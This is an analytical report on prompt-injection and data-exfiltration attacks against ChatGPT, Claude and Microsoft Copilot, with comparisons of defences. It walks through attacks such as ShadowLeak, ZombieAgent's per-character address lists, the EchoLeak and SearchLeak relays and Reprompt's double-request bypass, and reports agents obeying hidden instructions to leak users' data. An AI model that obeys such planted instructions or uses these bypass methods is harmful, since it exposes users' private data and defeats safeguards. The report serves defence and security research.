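Willison welcomed Anthropic's results but asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop. Suppose a developer is using a third-party software package whose documentation says to download some files with a small helper program before running the tests. Programmers follow instructions like this all the time. If the helper is malicious, it sends out all the data it can reach as soon as it runs.

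The probe would find ordinary documentation, and the classifier would find an ordinary command that fits the user's task. The harmful part is inside the helper program, which neither has examined. *Kairos* found the same weakness in any monitor that checks only the actions an agent declares. An egress rule on the machine would still apply, because the helper has to open a connection to send anything.

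Something similar happened within three weeks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) explains that Rehberger got past auto mode by getting Claude Code to run hostile code that it had downloaded but not examined. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to shut the program down, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger reported success rates of 60–80%, but these come from very few runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) gives the counts as three out of five for the main version, and three and four out of five for two variants.

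Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Strictly speaking, it therefore doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720. But attackers can use kinds of attack that a test didn't measure. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outbound network access, and keeping credentials out of their reach.

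### How reliable human approval is

The traditional alternative to an automated reviewer is a person who approves each action. Anthropic compared the two in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

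Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Auto mode let through 116, and the testers refused six of those, about 5%, so human review adds very little as a second check.

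The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with their own files at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But evidence from real use is not encouraging. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people evidently do read what they are approving when the question is infrequent and worth thinking about.

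Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The study made no attempt to justify the dangerous command it used. An attacker would try to make the command look reasonable, which would presumably make it harder for both people and auto mode to catch.

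### Results from late 2026

Detection improved quickly during 2026, and adding safeguards around a model sometimes made a large difference. According to Anthropic figures that VentureBeat reported in May, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. This is about the strongest evidence available for putting classifiers around a model.

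OpenAI has concentrated on training its models with new injections produced by an attacking model called GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues had concluded from earlier research on image recognition that training works only if it includes attacks optimised as it proceeds, as OpenAI's does, and then only against the kinds of attack it includes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the success rate of indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of them, so 0.21% succeeded.

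The second half of the advice may explain why results on other people's attacks are weaker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, because a larger collection can consist largely of the same attack repeated.

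Repeated attempts still help the attacker, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February on a task with a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would almost certainly succeed within 25. The measured success rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards, so attacks seem to fail in some cases however often they are repeated. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. A single success rate for a model can therefore mislead, because the rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

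The most recent outside comparison is *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor in November 2026. PromptArmor took attacks that its researchers had found in real products and built them into office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error are wide, at plus or minus 2.2 percentage points for Gemini and 4.2 for the Claude models.

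Opus 5 is one of the models against which no attack had succeeded in 720 attempts in July. The two tests are not directly comparable, since Trajectory Labs tested the model in Claude Code at high reasoning effort and PromptArmor tested it on office work at medium effort. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in finding attacks that work. But real attackers look for such attacks too, and changing the task and the attacker was enough to raise the attack success rate against the same model from zero to one in ten.

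Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Data can also leak without an injection. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The model's data exfiltration rate was 4.3%, and 4.5% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. When a leak starts with a misunderstanding, there is no hostile text for a classifier to detect, but a limit on where data can be sent still applies.

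## ChatGPT and Claude: rules on which web addresses an assistant may open

Restricting which web addresses an assistant may open limits where data can go. In the invented example, Dana's assistant made up a picture address containing her bank details, and the details leaked when it opened that address. A rule against opening made-up addresses would have stopped the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted such rules, but researchers have got past most versions, often by finding a way to send data without breaking the rule.

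### The image leak and the first address check

In April 2023 Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image in its answer, the same route as in Dana's case. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a later post on his blog Embrace The Red, he recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content security policy that generally stopped images from loading.

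OpenAI released its first fix in December 2023, and Rehberger examined it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the page did not request the image. OpenAI did not publish how the service classified addresses.

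Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He could not see why the image for "a" loaded but the one for "d" did not. He then leaked the word "hi" through two separate image requests.

The check improved protection for people who used ChatGPT in a browser. An attacker could previously take long passages of a conversation in a single request, but now had to take them one character at a time, with most of the characters missing. iPhone app users were no better protected, because the check ran in the web page and OpenAI had not yet added it to the app.

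### Addresses from the prompt and sites on the trusted list

ChatGPT could also open web pages itself, and by June 2024 it had a separate rule for this. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, found that ChatGPT would open an address only if it appeared in the prompt. This rule looks sufficient, because an attacker who wrote the address should learn nothing from receiving a request for it.

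Schwartzman got around the rule with a list of addresses, one for each age range, hidden in a long piece of code that a victim might paste into ChatGPT. The model opened the address that matched the user's age. None of the addresses contained private data, but the attacker could tell the user's age range from which one the model opened. The user didn't need to have stated an age, because the model could infer it from a remark about retiring in five years.

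A more elaborate version sent a postcode digit by digit. It relied on a flaw in the check, which also accepted shortened forms of listed addresses. A stricter comparison would stop that version, but not the one that used a list of age ranges, which followed the rule as OpenAI intended it.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, classed the report as not applicable. Schwartzman predicted a "cat and mouse game" as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses that users provided.

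Meanwhile, other researchers found that url_safe trusted some sites too much. Rehberger's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, August 2025) showed that url_safe accepted a Microsoft cloud-storage domain. Anyone can open a storage account there and read its request log. Attackers could therefore put any text in the address, as in 2023, and the check no longer hindered them. Rehberger had reported this to OpenAI in October 2024.

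*OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a narrower gap, in which url_safe always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing gives each site in its search results a bing.com link that forwards visitors to the site, so a link to an attacker's page could pass the check. These links can't be altered, so an attacker couldn't add data to one. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead get one page indexed for each letter of the alphabet and have ChatGPT spell out the data by displaying the links in order.

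### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes the next attack, which worked on ChatGPT when a user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent read the email, collected names and addresses from other messages, added them to a web address the attacker controlled, and opened that address without using the user's browser.

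The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so neither a check on images in the user's browser nor the firewall at the user's company could stop it. Radware points out that even a strict allowlist on the company's network would not have helped, because no private data left that network during the attack. Egress control has to be applied where the traffic leaves, so only the vendor can apply it to an agent that runs in the vendor's cloud.

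The attack worked about half the time with a simple instruction and a plain address. It worked much more often when Radware made the instruction sound urgent and the address look like a compliance service. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that the attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and that OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to modify web addresses. ChatGPT could then open an address only exactly as provided, even when instructed to add something to it.

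This was very close to the rule that Schwartzman had found in ordinary ChatGPT more than a year earlier. ShadowLeak could not have worked under that rule, so OpenAI had probably released Deep Research without it.

### ZombieAgent

Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a way around the rule on 26 September 2025, eight days after the company published ShadowLeak. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that contained 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent found the private data and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in order. It never modified an address, so the rule did not block any of them. Schwartzman had used the same idea for age ranges.

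Requests don't always arrive in the order an agent makes them, so Babo added numbered copies of each address, one for every position in the text. The numbers let the attacker's server put the characters back in order. Covering every letter and digit in a block of ten characters took 360 addresses.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Even before the fix, the exact-address rule had slowed theft, because each request could carry only one character instead of a passage of text. That limit seriously hinders copying a mailbox but only slightly hinders stealing a password. The attacker needed little preparation, since anyone can generate a few hundred addresses and paste them into an email.

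Babo also got past two rules meant to stop an attack from outlasting one conversation. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. But it could read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. Babo used a shared file to plant an instruction in memory that told ChatGPT to read a particular email whenever the user wrote something. The addresses were in that email rather than in memory, so neither rule applied.

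In another variant, ChatGPT sent the attacker's server the email addresses of people in the victim's inbox, and the server emailed the same hidden instructions to each of them.

### OpenAI's public index

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter check, which it also set out in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The check depends on where an address was first seen. An address that became public independently of any user's conversation is very unlikely to contain that user's private data.

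The check has three steps:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch a page or an image automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still choose to open it.

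If Dana's assistant had put her account numbers into a picture's address, the system would not have found that address in the index, because no public page had linked to it. The 37 addresses in Babo's email would also have failed, unless the crawler had already found them. An address would no longer pass just because it appeared word for word in the email.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it as incomplete protection, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. A short list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Matching the whole address avoids much of this, because an attacker can't build a new address on a trusted site and have the agent open it automatically.

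According to OpenAI, the check guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. It does not guarantee that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. The guarantee is limited to quiet leaks because, once the warning appears, protection depends on the user's attention, as with any permission prompt. This warning does, however, show the address and state what could leak.

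Embrace The Red reports Rehberger's understanding that ChatGPT also treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the session. People would find it strange if ChatGPT refused to open a link they had just typed. But Schwartzman's victim pasted in the attacker's text, including its addresses. If pasted text still counts as the user's own, an attacker can still get an address treated as safe this way.

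Rehberger dates the new protections to around August 2025, before Babo's report. Babo's attack still worked, so the check probably did not yet cover the route it used. Radware does not describe the December fix, which may have extended the check to that route. Rehberger still worries about such gaps, because some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and could release a new feature without it. That had already happened with the iPhone app, and apparently with Deep Research.

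### Claude's web fetch rule

When Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers using Claude in September 2025, it included a rule on which addresses Claude could open. According to the documentation, which Willison quoted, Claude could not construct its own addresses and could fetch only those that the user had provided or that had come from earlier searches or fetched pages. Anthropic acknowledged that some risk remained and advised developers not to use the tool where Claude handled untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

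Willison tested the consumer version of Claude and found that it couldn't open an address it had constructed. However, he noted that many applications join outside text to the user's message before sending it to the model, so an address from a stranger's email could count as one the user had provided. Developers could also restrict the tool to chosen domains, which Willison considered a much stronger protection if none of those domains could be used to send data out. That condition is hard to ensure, as the domain list in Anthropic's Claude Cowork later showed.

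The weak point was the permission to open addresses from fetched pages. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Ayush Paul published an attack on 9 July 2026 that used this permission. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop. When Claude visited, the site claimed that an AI assistant had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Claude followed the links, and the site recorded which ones it chose.

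Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. The site showed the false directory only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Claude never constructed an address itself. It followed links from pages it had fetched, which the documentation had listed as permitted ten months earlier. The attacker had written those links and could write more after seeing which one Claude chose, but the rule treated them as safe because Claude had not written them.

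That gave Paul an advantage over Babo, who had to include every address in the email beforehand. A site that generates new links on each page can spell out a name of any length, and it can make every address new, which keeps the letters in order. OpenAI's index check would make this much harder, because the crawler can't have already recorded a page that the site creates during the attack.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, a fix that Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports. The attacker could no longer supply new addresses during the attack, so the fix did more than force the attacker to change methods.

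The fix also limits ordinary browsing. If Claude reads the contents page of a manual, it can't open a chapter from there unless a search also finds the chapter or the user supplies the link. ChatGPT can follow such a link if the crawler has recorded it. Claude's rule is simpler to check and needs no index of its own, but it blocks more ordinary pages than ChatGPT's does.

As dyb argues, closing this channel does not make the tool "read-only", because any page request still sends the site some information. The risk depends on how much an attacker can learn from a request.

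### How much the choice of an address can convey

Suppose an agent can open any of *N* addresses on an attacker's site. When it opens one, the attacker learns which of *N* possibilities the agent chose, which amounts to

log₂(*N*) bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the agent makes *k* requests, can repeat addresses, and the requests arrive in order, the attacker can distinguish *N*^*k* possibilities. That is *k* × log₂(*N*) bits.

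With Babo's 37 addresses, each request conveys about 5.2 bits. With 1,000 addresses, each request conveys almost 10 bits, and two requests can distinguish a million values (1,000 × 1,000). A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so two permitted page visits would be enough to reveal it.

| Addresses the agent can choose from | Bits per request | Requests needed for a six-digit login code | Requests needed for an eight-digit account number |
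|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 27 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 2 |

These are the minimum numbers of requests, and they assume the model converts the secret into the right choices without a mistake. In 2024 Schwartzman had to supply a small program for ChatGPT to run because it couldn't reliably follow a simpler scheme. Sending one character per request is easier for the model but takes six requests for the code and eight for the account number.

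The same arithmetic applies with the index check, but only the attacker's pages that are already in the index count towards *N*. A determined attacker could prepare thousands of such pages, and Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 already. Rehberger also notes that OpenAI acknowledges the remaining leak in its paper.

After Anthropic's fix, the same formula applies to Claude, with *N* as the number of the attacker's pages that Claude's searches return. If a search returned ten of them, the choice of which one to open would convey about 3.3 bits. An attacker who could make Claude run more searches would increase *N*.

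These rules protect the bulk of a mailbox far better than they protect a short code inside it. Leaking a 2,000-character email at one character per request takes 2,000 requests. Even with 1,000 addresses and perfect encoding, it would take more than 1,000 requests if the text used only the 37 characters in Babo's scheme. ShadowLeak could put a whole passage into a single address.

### What caching and a ban on repeat visits would add

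Rehberger suggests two ways to reduce the remaining leak. The system can cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit in that time doesn't reach the attacker's server, or it can refuse to open the same address twice in a session. ChatGPT may already do some of this. Schwartzman found in 2024 that it would not visit an address again, and Tenable later noticed that it could answer questions about a page it had already opened without returning to the site.

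With only 37 addresses, either measure limits the agent to at most 37 requests that the attacker can see. If the attacker can also see their order, and the agent opens all 37, there are 37! possible sequences, which can encode about 143 bits. If the attacker can't see the order, it learns only whether the agent opened each address, which is at most 37 bits in total. Without the limit, the leak could continue for as long as the session did.

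Either measure is much less effective against an attacker who has many addresses and a short secret to send. Using two different addresses from a list of 1,000, the attacker can still send any of 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 values, compared with 1,000,000 if repeats are allowed. Babo's numbered copies also avoid repeats, because each position in the text has its own set of addresses. An attacker could divide 999 addresses into 27 sets of 37 and send 27 characters without using any address twice.

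However, a ban on repeats means the attacker needs 37 pages for each character of the secret. A 2,000-character email would require 74,000 pages, all in OpenAI's index beforehand. The ban is therefore more useful with the index check than without it, because without the check an attacker can simply make up new addresses and list them in an email.

A cap on the number of pages would limit both kinds of attacker. Schwartzman found that ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. Ten requests, each to one of 1,000 addresses, convey about 100 bits, which is enough for a bank account number or a short password but not for the text of a letter. A lower cap would interfere with research, because an agent that compares ten sources has to open ten pages.

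If the crawler kept copies of the pages it recorded, the agent could read those instead of contacting the site. The attacker would then learn nothing from which page the agent chose, however many pages were in the index. But the copies would be out of date for news and prices, which people ask assistants to look up.

### Whether the attacker's costs rose

The rules against constructing addresses increased the number of requests an attacker needs the most, because they cut what one request could leak from a passage of text to roughly one character. The index check barely changes that amount, but it makes preparation harder. The attacker has to publish pages and wait for the crawler to find them, whereas ZombieAgent needed only a list in an email. If several victims use the same pages at once, the attacker may also struggle to separate their data, because all the requests come from OpenAI's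 servers.

Not every round made attacks harder. The trusted storage domain let attackers use the whole address again, and ShadowLeak did the same through an agent that the existing rule apparently did not cover. Sending data one character at a time attracted attention because it worked without breaking the rule, but attackers gained far more where no effective rule applied. OpenAI may gain more from making sure that every feature uses the index check than from reducing the last few bits that can leak. People with short, very important secrets can turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables many of the tools that could leak them.

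Even if the rules covered every web address, there would be other ways for data to leak. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The path used the domain name system, the directory in which a computer looks up a site's name before connecting to it. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an attacker could encode private data in the lookup itself, so ChatGPT never had to open a web page. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after publishing its account of the index check. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

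## Microsoft Copilot: repeated leaks past output and network rules

Microsoft was quicker than OpenAI to stop image leaks, starting with Bing Chat. Its later assistants, which it sells as Copilot, have several controls that should keep private data from leaving. Between June 2025 and August 2026, outside researchers published five attacks that got past these controls.

The attacks affected three products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for businesses and can search an employee's email, files, calendar and chats. Copilot Personal is for consumers, who can connect it to accounts such as Gmail. Copilot Cowork is a newer business agent that carries out longer tasks, such as reviewing a week's work.

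| Attack | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Last control to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot (business) | January 2025 | May 2025 | Content security policy |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal (consumer) | August 2025 | January 2026 | Check on the addresses Copilot opens |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal (consumer) | December 2025 | August 2026 | Block on running prompts from links |
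| Copilot Cowork leak | Copilot Cowork (business) | Published May 2026 | No fix reported | Approval before sending messages |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search (business) | Date not published | By June 2026 | Content security policy |

### How Microsoft says it defends Copilot

In July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft described three groups of defences. The first is meant to prevent injections from working. Microsoft writes system prompts that limit opportunities for injection, and it marks outside text with a technique called Spotlighting. The application puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between the words, or encodes the whole text, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Spotlighting is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated.

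The second group tries to detect injections. A classifier called Prompt Shields looks for known kinds of attack in several languages and can alert a company's security team. Like Spotlighting, it is probabilistic.

The third group limits the harm if an injection gets through. Companies can label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them. Some actions need the user's approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also deterministically blocks known ways of sending data out. After Johann Rehberger reported an image leak, Microsoft blocked that method and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Microsoft says it fixes every reported flaw and looks for variants of it.

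That is a demanding standard. The five disclosures show some of the variants that got past the controls, but not how many other attacks the controls stopped.

### EchoLeak: a relay inside the allowlist

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's private data. Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security had to get past three controls:

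1. **The injection classifier.** The team worded its instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received the email, and never mentioned AI. The classifier did not flag the message.
2. **Link removal.** Copilot deleted links and images that pointed outside the company from its answers. But Markdown, the notation that Copilot uses to format its answers, allows several ways of writing a link, and Microsoft's filter missed some of them.
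3. **The content security policy.** This blocked the image request to the attacker's server, so the team looked for a permitted site that would make the request instead.

A relay is a permitted service that passes data on to a destination that is not permitted. The team first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams worked without an invitation. The browser asked Teams for a picture, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the private data. The content security policy controls only the browser's requests, so it did not block the request from Microsoft's server.

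Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. But Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering one of the employee's questions. To make this more likely, the team wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under headings for common office topics, such as leave of absence. They also told the reader not to refer to the email, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

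Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page from the same group, states that companies can set Copilot to ignore external emails. The two accounts may describe different times, since Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) attributes such an option to Microsoft's patches. The setting would be a serious drawback for a firm like Dana's, because her assistant could no longer help with suppliers' price lists.

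According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft began fixing it in the spring and finished in May. Aim published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had not affected any customers.

Ravia also printed the list of sites the Copilot page could load images from. It has 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a domain. The SharePoint entry, for instance, covers the sites of all SharePoint customers, including any an attacker sets up. Another entry covers all of bing.com, which became important a year later.

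### Reprompt and CoSnitch: Copilot opens the address itself

Copilot Personal can fetch web pages, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need an image or a relay. Reprompt and CoSnitch both began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's Copilot site. The link contained a hostile prompt, which Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it, so Spotlighting had no outside document to mark.

In *Reprompt*, Taler (2026), a researcher at the security company Varonis, found and bypassed two of Copilot's safeguards against leaks. Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, so Taler disguised the request as a puzzle. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from an address before opening it, but this check covered only the first request, so Taler had Copilot do everything twice. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but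 sent it in the second.

Taler suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request to save time. This limit made the check almost useless against anyone who knew about the limit, and it violated the principle of complete mediation.

The attacker's server could also send back a new question with each page, and Copilot would put the answer in the next address it opened. An attacker could ask for the user's location, then for a summary of their last conversation, and keep asking even after the user had closed the tab. This is the command and control stage of the kill chain. Because these questions came from the server, a security tool could not find them by inspecting the original link.

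According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Reprompt was reported in August 2025 and patched in January 2026. The attack did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before the Reprompt patch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a prompt in a link would normally only fill in the text box, and the user would still have to press Enter. The researchers found an undocumented setting that, when added to the link, ran the prompt immediately. They discovered it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt without the user. Copilot's answers included the name of the setting and a description of the protections that were supposed to disable it, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it.

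The prompt could then make Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar, add the results to a web address, and summarise the page at that address. Varonis describes no further control that blocked this. Encoding the results also helped hide passwords and similar data from any filter that looked for them.

ShadowLeak had taken data from ChatGPT by essentially the same method. By the time Varonis reported CoSnitch, OpenAI and Anthropic both had rules against opening constructed addresses, and either rule would have stopped this form of the attack.

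Microsoft released patches for CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because Varonis also notes that the theft looks like Copilot's normal web traffic.

A related flaw let hidden text on a web page add instructions to Copilot's lasting memory when the user asked for a summary. Such instructions can do harm even if no data leaves. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence assistants' memories through links in "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example by telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

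### Copilot Cowork: a message to the user's own inbox

The main safeguard in Copilot Cowork was user approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting a message in Teams. In separate guidance on prompt injection, Microsoft describes asking the user to confirm risky actions as the last line of defence.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an exception for messages addressed to the user. Cowork sent these without asking, and the user couldn't change this. The messages could leak data because they could contain a picture from an outside server. When the user opened one in Teams or Outlook, the program requested the picture, and the data in the picture's address went to the attacker. The exception probably seemed harmless because only the user received the messages.

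The data consisted of download links to the user's files. Cowork can obtain these links, and they work for anyone who has them, without signing in. A link is much shorter than most files, and an attacker who has it can download the file without sending it through the assistant. A limit on how much data each request can carry therefore gives less protection here than it did in the ChatGPT cases.

PromptArmor hid its injection in a skill, a file of instructions that users can add to Cowork and often download from the internet. The injection took up five of the file's 81 lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork used the skill and carried out the whole attack in all five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a precise success rate, but they show that the attack was repeatable.

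Cowork's automatic setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more capable model, for the whole task, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. The user could read a record of the agent's actions, but it never showed the malicious part of the message. If the user scheduled the review to run weekly, it could leak new files each time.

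*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the disclosure on 26 May 2026. PromptArmor describes the leak as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and does not report a patch. It suggests that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, which stops users from obtaining the links. But users could then open the affected files only in a browser, and could not print them, sync them or use them in apps such as Word and Excel. It would be less disruptive for Microsoft to require approval for any message that contains an external image, or to stop Outlook and Teams from loading such images in messages an agent has sent.

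Cowork also had a flaw in the isolated environment where it runs code. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how code inside that environment could use a file service outside it as a relay. Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2026.

### SearchLeak, step by step

SearchLeak combined Reprompt's way in with EchoLeak's way out. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which business customers use to search their company's data. It worked like this:

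1. The attacker sends an employee a link to the search page, with a prompt in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious links are unlikely to block it.
2. The employee clicks the link. Copilot treats the query as instructions and searches the employee's mailbox for a recent email.
3. Copilot begins to write an answer. It includes the code for an image, and the image's address contains the title of the email.
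4. The browser displays the answer piece by piece as it arrives. As soon as it receives the image code, it requests the image.
5. The content security policy allows the request because it goes to Bing. The request uses Bing's search-by-image feature, which can take the address of a picture and fetch the picture for analysis.
6. Bing's server requests the picture from the attacker's server, which records the address and the email title in it.
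7. Copilot finishes its answer. Microsoft's filter then converts the image code into harmless text, but the data has already left.

An email title alone can be valuable because some services put login codes there, and the title in Varonis's demonstration contained a security code. An attacker could also use the prompt to request other data the employee had permission to see, including meeting details and company files.

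The attack exploited three weaknesses: Copilot ran a prompt from a link, the filter cleaned the answer too late, and Bing acted as a relay. Unlike the filter in EchoLeak, which missed some forms of link, this one recognised the dangerous code. It failed because Microsoft applied it only to the finished answer, and the browser had started acting on the answer before then.

### Which weakness to fix

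Varonis writes that "each link in the chain is necessary". Without the prompt in the link, the attacker couldn't have gotten the image code into the answer. If the filter had run in time, the browser would not have requested the image. Without Bing, the content security policy would have blocked the request. Fixing any one of the three would have stopped SearchLeak, as the kill chain model predicts.

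The three fixes aren't equally good, because an attacker can look for a replacement for whichever part Microsoft removes. The table compares these and two broader fixes, based on how each attack worked.

| Change | SearchLeak | EchoLeak | Reprompt and CoSnitch link attacks | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run a prompt from a link automatically | Stops it | No effect | Stops them | No effect |
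| Clean the answer before the browser displays it | Stops it | Stops it if the filter recognises every form of link and image | No effect | No effect |
| Stop Bing from acting as a relay | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Never load an image from an address the model wrote | Stops it | Stops the zero-click version | No effect | Stops it only if Outlook and Teams apply the rule too |
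| Restrict the addresses Copilot can fetch | No effect | No effect | Stops them | No effect |

Closing the Bing relay is the narrowest fix. Researchers have now found relays behind three of the 29 entries on the list that Ravia printed (SharePoint, Teams and Bing), and there may be others. Varonis advises companies to review every permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses. That is good advice but hard to follow completely, because a domain as large as Bing contains many services and its owner can add another at any time. A content security policy can permit particular paths instead of a whole domain, which would leave fewer services to check.

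Blocking prompts in links would stop a whole class of attacks, and users would have to do little more than press Enter one extra time. But hostile text could still arrive in an email, as it did in EchoLeak, and data could then leak through the same image request.

Cleaning the answer before the browser displays it is more useful because it works however the injection arrived and whichever relay the attacker has found. Varonis recommends it partly because a model's output is untrusted from the first word. But the filter must still recognise every way of writing an image, and EchoLeak showed how easy it is to miss one.

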